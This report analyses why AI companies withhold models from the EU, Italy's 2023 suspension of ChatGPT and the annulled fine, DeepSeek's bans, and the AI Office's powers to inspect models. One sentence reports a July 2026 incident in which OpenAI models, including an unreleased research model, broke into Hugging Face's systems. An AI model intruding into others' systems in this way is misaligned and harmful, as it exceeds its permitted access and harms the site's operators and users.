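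The UK got Muse two weeks before the EU, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). Laws that apply in the EU but not in the UK could therefore explain about two weeks of the 90 days. Data protection law, which is largely the same in both, could explain more, but the dates would be much the same if Meta had simply launched at home before expanding abroad. GovAI's method, which compares release dates with those in the US, would still count this as a delay.

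Both Dots and Muse reached EU consumers after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The prospect of fines under the AI Act evidently did not keep either product out for long.

### Withholding as a bargaining move

A company might also withhold a product to pressure lawmakers into softening the rules. In the invented example with a 2% legal risk, the company launches because waiting would cost €60 million and save only €40 million. But if a rule change would be worth €5 billion to the company, and withholding the product made that change one percentage point more likely, waiting would be worth another €50 million. The total benefit of €90 million would exceed the €60 million cost, so the company would wait.

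OpenAI made the best-known threat of this kind. On 24 May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, warned against blackmail in response. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

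OpenAI never acted on the threat, which would have been harder to believe by 2025. When it announced that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, it also set out plans for data centres and school projects in Europe. It still asked for simpler rules in the same announcement, which shows that companies can lobby without withholding anything.

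Meta's behaviour in 2024 fits the bargaining view better. On 19 September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of several European companies, including Spotify and Ericsson, asked regulators in an open letter for quick and clear decisions on training with European data. Six days later Meta released Llama 3.2 with the licence that excluded the EU.

Meta also said in June 2024 that without Europeans' data it could offer only a second-rate assistant, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. In March 2025 it launched the assistant there anyway. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* reports that the text model had not been trained on EU users' data, and that the assistant could not create images or answer questions about images. A similar version might have been good enough to launch in 2024.

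Apple's decision drew the same suspicion. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took it as an admission that Apple expected its AI features to shut out competitors.

The main reply is that the delays were real and hurt the companies a lot. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta complained that launching its AI assistant in Europe had taken longer than it would have liked because of the region's "complex regulatory system". Meta had an interest in blaming regulation, but it also gave up 18 months of European users while more than 700 million people a month were using the assistant elsewhere.

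ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) goes further than Meta did, reporting that the Irish regulator, the DPC, had stopped the release. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* quotes the DPC, which had been examining the assistant "over recent months" with other European authorities and intended to keep it under review. That examination weakens the inference that Meta could simply have launched its text-only assistant in 2024.

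Companies also moved quickly once regulators were satisfied. Google launched Bard a month after the DPC asked for its documents, and Meta began training within a week of the DPC's announcement in May 2025. The GDPR had not changed in either case, so a company holding out for a change in the law would have kept waiting.

Pressure also works only if lawmakers notice it. Apple and Meta publicly blamed regulation in 2024, but OpenAI and Meta gave no public reason for leaving European consumers out of Dots and Muse in September 2026. They may have given one in private. Competition also discourages the tactic, since rivals can win customers during every week of absence. OpenAI released Dots to European consumers five days before Meta released Muse to them.

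Legal risk is enough to explain the delay of Bard and the pause in Meta's training, and bargaining adds little to the explanation of Dots and Muse. Bargaining is most plausible as a motive for withholding multimodal Llama and Apple Intelligence, because the companies complained in public and stood to gain from a change in the rules. If lawmakers soften a rule because a company has stayed away, they give the next company a reason to stay away too.

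## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

When a company withholds a model, it usually acts before any regulator does. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority, Garante Privacy (the Garante), acted first, and OpenAI had to satisfy it before returning to the market. The fullest account of the case is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its investigation. It gives the Garante's side, though it reports OpenAI's defence at length.

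### The data breach and the order

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial credit card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI thought this could have affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy, or roughly one in 4,000 of the about 1.8 million people who used ChatGPT there that month.

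OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's DPC within the GDPR's 72-hour limit. It chose the DPC because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and it assumed that the DPC would tell the other authorities. The Garante instead learned of the breach from the press and opened an investigation.

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order that provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also produced false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

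The Italian news agency AGI, in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), reported the order as a stop to ChatGPT, but the Garante had restricted the use of data and had not told OpenAI to block anyone. ChatGPT can hardly answer an account holder without processing personal data, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI told the Garante straight away that it wanted to cooperate. The Garante gave the company 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply.

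### Nine conditions

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April. Its executives met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company then asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven of the nine conditions listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
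|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2. Let people, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from others | 30 April | Opened an online form for people in Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false output about them, or have the data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
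| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
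| 7. Ask users' ages and turn minors away | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, with a start by 30 September | Sent a list of options on 31 May and chose a supplier on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview, two newspaper advertisements and a web page without agreeing them first |

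On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. OpenAI had met two of the seven only loosely, since it could not yet correct false statements reliably and its age check admitted teenagers who said that a parent had agreed. The Garante did not reimpose the ban over either, and it later counted several of the changes in OpenAI's favour when it fined the company.

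The ban produced some of the changes OpenAI made and probably sped up the rest. OpenAI accepted that it had offered non-users no way to opt out until the Garante intervened, and it had no age check before the ban. But by its own account, its lawyers began documenting a legal basis for training in January 2023, and in February it gave users an online form for opting out. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore probably goes too far when it credits the ban and pressure from other European investigations with changes that OpenAI would never have made voluntarily.

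OpenAI opened its objection form to users across Europe, including those in countries whose regulators had not blocked ChatGPT. Only Italian users lost access to the service, for four weeks.

OpenAI had more trouble with the two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return. The Garante objected strongly to the information campaign because OpenAI had run it without agreeing the content. In June the Garante said OpenAI's revised plans for newspapers and television were below its expectations. OpenAI met its deadlines on age verification, the second by one day. It hired Yoti, a company that can estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. That error makes it hard to tell 12-year-olds from 14-year-olds, though Yoti also offered checks based on identity documents.

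The Garante had reserved the right to act again if OpenAI did not meet its demands, but a second ban over a publicity campaign would have been hard to justify to Italian users. It had most of its leverage before 28 April, but left two of the demands until after that date.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR in January 2024, and on 2 November it found five violations. OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante, settled on a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, informed people properly, checked users' ages, or run the campaign as ordered. The Garante fined it €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media. It announced the decision on 20 December.

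OpenAI's legal position had changed in the meantime. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers for its cross-border use of data mainly to one lead authority, the one in the country of that base. A company without one answers to each national authority within that authority's territory. OpenAI had no EU base when the Garante banned ChatGPT. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base and became its lead authority.

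The Garante therefore divided the case. It kept the violations that it thought OpenAI had completed before that date. The failure to report the data breach, for example, was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed. It sent Ireland the questions that were still open, such as whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the GDPR's rule on accuracy, and whether legitimate interests can justify OpenAI's training.

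The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The trade publication PPC Land summarizes the court's reasons, which were released on 28 May. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that an open case moves to the new lead authority when a company sets up an EU base. The Garante read this as covering only ongoing breaches. The court held that it covered any case without a final decision, and the Garante issued its final decision more than eight months after Ireland took over. The court also took support for its reading from other national authorities having handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

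OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court based its annulment on jurisdiction alone and didn't examine the other nine. It therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two lawyers whose analysis PPC Land reports, point out that the court took the case from Italy without saying that Ireland could punish what OpenAI did before it had an Irish base, so possibly nobody can. They also argue that other companies could do the same by launching with no EU base, then opening one in a country of their choice before any investigation ends.

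OpenAI doesn't appear to have moved to Ireland to escape Italy. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and said it had been planning to do so since before the breach. The lead-authority rule also has a good purpose, to spare companies contradictory national decisions about the same conduct. But the loophole exists whatever OpenAI intended. A single judge in a court of first instance issued the judgment, and the Garante could still appeal when PPC Land wrote about it in June 2026.

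OpenAI's real penalty was therefore four weeks without Italian users, plus the cost of the changes. Courts often reduce or annul GDPR fines. PPC Land cites an estimate that about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested. If companies come to expect this, the threat of a fine will give them less reason to withhold models, and regulators will have more reason to prefer suspension, which hurts a company immediately, before any court rules.

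### What the ban did to Italian programmers

Because the ban began suddenly, applied to one country and ended after four weeks, economists could treat it as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Three studies used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each compared the change in Italian developers' activity with the change elsewhere, assuming that activity in both places would have moved in parallel without the ban.

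Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked about 8,200 developers in Italy, Austria and France, comparing the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among developers who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half. Over the next three working days, the difference was not statistically significant. The study found no effect among developers who listed no organisation.

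On an average day, only 2.4% of the developers with an organisation published a release. The sample had about 960 such developers in Italy, so a drop by half amounts to around 12 fewer people publishing each day. This was the only significant result among the eight comparisons that Kreitmeir and Raschky made for those two days, and the developers' overall activity did not fall.

They found clearer evidence that people tried to get round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than searches in other EU countries would predict, on a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a tool that worked. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations. The number using Tor's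 publicly listed entry points barely changed. Searching for a VPN doesn't mean someone successfully connected, and Tor users are a small minority, so these figures don't show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky initially thought that developers had lost time looking for a workaround and then returned to normal. A year later they replaced the paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and used a window of four working days on each side of the ban. This time, they found no significant overall effect on how much Italians produced.

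But less experienced developers, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to show some output on the first two working days of the ban. About 23% of them did so on an average day, so the increase was roughly two developers in every hundred. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, though they closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests).

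Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the explanation that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023 and that beginners took longer to spot the errors. They concede that it may simply have distracted people. The increase in beginners' output is statistically weak, since on two of their three measures it meets only the loosest conventional threshold for significance.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argued that a few days is too short to judge software work, which runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. It also cut the rate at which developers took up new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such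 as reviewing other people's code and joining discussions rose by 9.6%.

The two later studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they did slightly better without it. The four-month study is a better guide than the four-day one to the effects of a lasting loss of access, because a team can easily get through four days on work already in progress. But over four months, more things besides the ban could have changed in one country and not in the others.

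GitHub's records do not show who used ChatGPT, so all three studies measured the effect of being in Italy during the ban rather than the effect of giving up ChatGPT. If many developers used VPNs to get around the ban, the effect on those who stopped using ChatGPT is larger than the estimates. However, many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, and Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds and rival chatbots had made little difference. Developers also still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that the ban did not affect.

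None of these findings measures whether Italy became worse at examining AI. The 8.4% fall in new programming languages is the closest evidence, since it suggests that people without a model learn some technical skills more slowly. But those programmers got the model back within a month, and writing in a new language is a very different skill from evaluating a frontier model.

### What the Garante learned

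The ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT quickly, but the Garante received most of the detailed information after the ban ended. On 4 April the Garante asked OpenAI how ChatGPT worked, what it told people about their data, how it kept out young children and what had happened in the breach. Two days later, OpenAI sent a letter that touched on the legal basis for training, in terms the Garante later called confused. The full reply arrived on 19 May, three weeks after ChatGPT returned.

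In that reply, OpenAI said that it trained its models on public web pages, licensed material, and data from users and hired trainers. It included its data protection impact assessment, with a first draft dated 24 February 2023. The Garante sent further questions in October, and OpenAI answered on 20 November. It said that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that it could not rule out in advance that the data included personal information. It also supplied its undated written case for relying on legitimate interests, but only because the Garante had asked for it.

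OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but could produce no record from before February 2023 of a legal basis for training. This was one of the main findings in the decision to fine the company.

The Garante obtained all this with its ordinary power to demand information, which it can use whether or not a service is running. None of the seven conditions for ChatGPT's return required OpenAI to tell the regulator anything about the model itself. The ban may still have helped the Garante get answers, because OpenAI had just seen that the regulator was willing to block it. Investigations opened without a ban in Spain, Poland, France and Germany would be a useful comparison, but none of those authorities has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch that shows what it learned.

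The Garante also gathered only a narrow range of information. As a privacy regulator, it asked about data, notices and children, and it got good answers. A safety evaluator would have learned little from its file about what GPT-4 could do or how it behaved under pressure. The Garante could have asked OpenAI about these things only where they concerned personal data.

The Garante probably lost little knowledge because of the ban. For four weeks ChatGPT had no lawful Italian users whose complaints could have alerted it to new problems. But the Garante was judging OpenAI on its conduct up to 30 March, and much of the evidence was in documents such as the privacy policy, which it could read without the service. It would have lost more in a year-long ban, because OpenAI changed its models and safeguards several times in 2023, and the Garante would have seen the results only from outside.

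Much of what the Garante learned should also remain usable after the annulment. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2019 opinion, a new lead authority can use evidence that an earlier one collected, and the Garante had already decided to send its file to Ireland. The public lost more of this information. The decision disappeared from the Garante's website after the court suspended it, and the Garante had removed confidential passages from the published text.

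A regulator can also stop a practice without removing the product. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X, the social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Users kept the chatbot, so there was still a service to monitor. This approach works when the objection is to one use of data, as with X. The Garante's objections to ChatGPT also covered its output and its lack of age checks, which were harder to separate from the service.

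### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The ban on ChatGPT worked because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market. It had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, had just begun selling subscriptions and was about to open an office in the EU. Less than two years later, the Garante took the same measure against a company with much less to lose.

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular worldwide within days. The Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek reportedly replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

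DeepSeek received no list of conditions and did not return quickly. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in place in March 2026, nearly 14 months later, and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free and had no EU base to protect, so it would have earned little by complying (R in the earlier calculation was close to zero).

Italian evaluators could still study DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes their weights. But the Garante had asked what DeepSeek did with the data that people typed into its app. Only the company could answer that, and it had little reason to do so once it was out of the market.

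South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did. In February 2025 the Korean privacy regulator had the company pause new downloads of its app, though existing users kept access. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and returned to the app stores in late April after making changes. It had rejected Italy's authority a few weeks earlier, so its attitude to foreign regulators must have been open to change.

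The gentler Korean pause may have helped. DeepSeek kept its Korean users throughout, so it still had them to lose if talks failed, and the regulator still had a working service to examine. An order can also exempt evaluators explicitly, but the Korean pause did not need to because it left the service running. Other explanations are possible, including commercial ones, and one company's dealings with two regulators are not enough to show which matters most.

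## Whether a regulator can inspect a model that is not sold in its territory

Italy's Garante could demand information from any organisation that handled Italians' personal data. It got detailed answers from OpenAI, which wanted its Italian users back, and little from DeepSeek, which denied that European law applied to it. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and can test a model itself. But the AI Act gives it these powers over the "providers" of general-purpose models, and a company that keeps a model off the EU market may not count as that model's provider.

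### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three powers over these companies, each more intrusive than the one before.

Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information. Christoph's list of these includes summaries of training data and the companies' own reports on their models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the technical documentation has to cover a model's architecture, training, testing, computing resources and energy use. The AI Office learns from these documents what the company has already found out and written down.

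The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can do this only if the documents were not enough to show whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists is the expected trigger for a risk investigation, though the article does not require one.

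The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Source code means the programs that train and run a model. The article does not mention the weights, so a company might dispute a demand for those. The Commission must state in each request the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which may make a formal request unnecessary.

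Under Article 93, as Christoph describes it, the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets one maximum for all infringements, including refusing access to a model, of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 1% and €7.5 million figures appear in Article 99, for companies that mislead national authorities, which may explain the mix-up. They would make a large company's maximum fine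 a third as high.

The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent failure, and must first give the company a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies, but sets no rate for them.

Withdrawal is the harshest of these measures and a poor way to get to inspect a model. Once the Commission orders a model off the market, the company loses its European earnings from that model, which were its main reason to cooperate. The Commission could still fine it for an earlier refusal, but if the company never sells its next model in the EU, the AI Office may have no right to see that one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can also say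 it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

### Why selling in the EU matters

The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access from its provider. Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is someone who develops such a model and places it on the Union market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Both definitions appear in the text of *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a company has never offered a model in the EU, its lawyers can argue that the model has no provider under the Act.

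The European Commission (2025) reads the Act more broadly. In its July 2025 guidelines, it treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, because it plans its computing budget in advance and can tell whether the model will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

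That seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, since a pre-training run is plainly development. The two are consistent if the duty to manage risks from pre-training onward applies only to companies that eventually sell the model in the EU. In its FAQ, the Commission asks companies to notify it of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", which supports this reading.

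On this reading, the AI Office's authority over a model still in development depends on what the company plans to do with it, and those plans can change. A company that notified the Commission and then decided not to release the model in Europe would at least have told the AI Office that the model exists.

The definition of systemic risk gives the Commission a better argument. It covers risks that affect the Union market through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security. Someone in another country could attack a European hospital with a model that is not sold in the EU. If the AI Office could investigate only models on sale in the EU, it would miss risks that the definition covers. But the enforcement articles refer to providers rather than risks, so a court would have to interpret them broadly to match the definition.

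The guidelines do not bind anyone, as the Commission's FAQ acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The case that the Act covers unreleased models

Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the evaluation group Apollo Research. Internal deployment means that a company lets its own staff use a model it has not released. This is normal practice, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

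Pistillo finds four ways to bring internal use within Article 2, which sets the Act's scope:

- The Act covers providers who put an AI system "into service", and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A company that opens an internal tool to its Dublin office would fit.
- It covers providers who place a system on the market. The Act defines this as supplying the system to the Union market, paid or free, as part of a "commercial activity", so that someone can distribute or use it there. Other EU product rules take "commercial activity" to mean any business context, which could include the company's own business.
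- It covers people and companies in the Union who use an AI system under their own authority, wherever its developer is.
- It covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the Union. An American lab could fall under this if it sent research by an internal system to its European staff.

Pistillo concedes that the market argument strains the ordinary meaning of the words. If the argument were right, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would mean almost the same thing.

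All four arguments concern AI *systems*, meaning a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things, but the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 concern *models*. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always use internal models this way, because a model without tools can do little for them. So the model would come within the Act along with the system.

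Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools but not its most powerful ones.

The case against starts with Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. If lawmakers had meant to cover models in internal use, they could have included "puts into service" for models too.

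Recital 97 also counts against Pistillo's use of it, because it says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this passage only in a footnote, but it seems the hardest one to answer. In its guidelines, the Commission turns this exception into a positive rule that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for something that is essential to a product for others or that affects the rights of people in the Union.

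Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that a company's lawyers use to summarise contracts is probably not essential to its chatbot, but a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product, or generates the data to train it, might be. As companies hand over more of their AI research to their own models, it becomes easier to argue that those models are essential to what they sell.

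Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab could try to claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research. Pistillo thinks this would usually fail, because "sole" rules out a model with any other use and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

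The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH gives lighter treatment to experiments done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and distinguishes them from work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture. On this analogy, a small model that researchers train to have a known flaw, in order to study it, would count as scientific research. A model used to find ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product development.

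Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Size is a doubtful test because some pure science, such as CERN's particle collider, is enormous. The GDPR takes a much broader view of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. Judging by purpose alone is also hard when basic research becomes a training method a year later.

Pistillo argues that the Article 2(8) exemption for work before release ends with any deployment, including an internal one, because once staff start using the model for their jobs, the company is no longer just developing it. This is reasonable for a finished model that hundreds of employees use every day, but less clear for an unfinished one in a security test, where the company can say it was only testing.

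Much like Pistillo, Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Andrš starts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role.

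Other lawyers are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how far the AI Office's powers extend into the testing stage, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. That seems the fairest summary. Pistillo shows that the Act can cover internal use, but its articles do not explicitly cover it. His argument depends on a step found in the preamble, which also contains an exception to that step. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one.

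Even if Pistillo's arguments were fully accepted, they would do little about models withheld from Europe. A model that Americans can buy and Europeans cannot is hardly an internal one. Its maker could not describe the American sales as research, but it would not need to, because the Act does not apply without some activity in the Union. Pistillo's arguments would help only if the company's European staff used the model or its output, and the company could prevent that by blocking its European offices too.

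### California's more direct rule

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, avoids much of this argument. As Pistillo quotes it, the law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, so nobody has to decide whether a company has placed anything on a market.

California can do this partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and they would still be Californian companies if they withheld a model from customers in the state. The EU mostly regulates companies based elsewhere, so it is natural for its law to apply when they sell to Europeans.

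The clause is also narrower than Article 92 because it requires developers to manage a risk but does not itself entitle state officials to test the model. Although California has a firmer claim on unreleased models, the EU has a stronger right to examine the models its law covers.

### Four hypothetical cases

If a company had a worldwide turnover of €40 billion a year, €8 billion of it from the EU, and sold a model there, the AI Office could demand documents from it and, if those were not enough, access to the model and its source code. Refusing could bring a fine of up to €1.2 billion, which is less than two months of the company's EU sales. The company would therefore have good reason to comply and little reason to leave the EU to escape the fine.

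The company's home government could still prevent an inspection. Under an order like the American one that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a company could not show a model to the Commission's staff without breaking American law, even if Article 92 clearly required it to.

If the same company withheld its newest model from Europe but kept selling its older ones there, the AI Office could demand any information about the older models. It would need an argument for inspecting the new one, and the Commission's guidelines contain two.

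One argument is that the withheld model may legally be the same as a model on sale. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as a single model. If the company sells Europeans a restricted version and gives Americans a stronger one from the same run, the AI Office could claim authority over both. The other argument applies if the company uses the withheld model internally. If it uses the model to check European customers' conversations for abuse, for instance, the Commission could call that use essential to the service.

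No court has tested either argument. If the company expects the maximum fine and thinks there is a 30% chance that the courts would side with the Commission, refusing has an expected cost of €360 million, while opening a few API accounts for evaluators costs almost nothing. A company with large European sales would therefore often do better to grant API access, perhaps while denying that it has to. It would resist harder over source code, which is a trade secret. Companies do not always see it this way or act quickly. The EU waited five months to test Claude Mythos, although it lacked these powers for most of that time.

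A third company has no customers, staff or offices in the EU. The AI Office could write to it, but the company could ignore the letter. It has no European revenue for the Commission to threaten and no model on the market to withdraw. The Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the Union only before it places a model on the market there, so this company would not need one. Like DeepSeek in Italy, it would have almost nothing to gain from answering.

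Such a company could still become a provider without meaning to. Suppose a business in Brazil builds the model into an app and sells the app in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market, and its developer is the provider unless the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Brazilian business is the provider. A developer that does not want European duties therefore has a reason to explicitly ban European use in its terms, which is a form of withholding.

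The last company publishes its model's weights under a licence that excludes people and businesses in the EU. The AI Office could download the weights without the company's help, as anyone can, but a public authority can hardly break a licence to do official tests. It might avoid this problem by appointing experts based outside the EU, if they meet the Act's criteria for independent experts. They could study the model closely, but they would learn little from the weights about the training data, the company's own safety tests or any version it had not released.

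Only the provider could supply those documents, and the licence may determine who the provider is. If the licence excludes the EU clearly enough, a business that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider. The AI Office could fine that business for failing to hand over the documents, but the business may never have had them. A withdrawal order could take the product off the market but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

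Llama 4's terms may not exclude the EU clearly enough, because the exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. A company outside the EU can therefore apparently put Llama 4 in a product and sell it to Europeans with Meta's permission. Under the Commission's guidelines, the exclusion must also cover products meant for the EU market, so Meta could arguably still be the provider.

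Meta probably couldn't rely on the Act's lighter rules for open-source models either. The Commission reserves those rules for models whose licences let anyone use them, and does not apply them to models with systemic risk. Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

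### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. The AI Office called each request a "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought understated its significance. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk got extra questions.

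Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put their number in the dozens. Soares reported that the questions included how the companies allow independent outside testing. The AI Office was therefore already asking about access, even if it was not yet demanding any for itself.

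On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Its authority over a particular version may depend on whether that version is available there.

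None of these accounts mentions a demand for access under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, within months of the main duties taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year.

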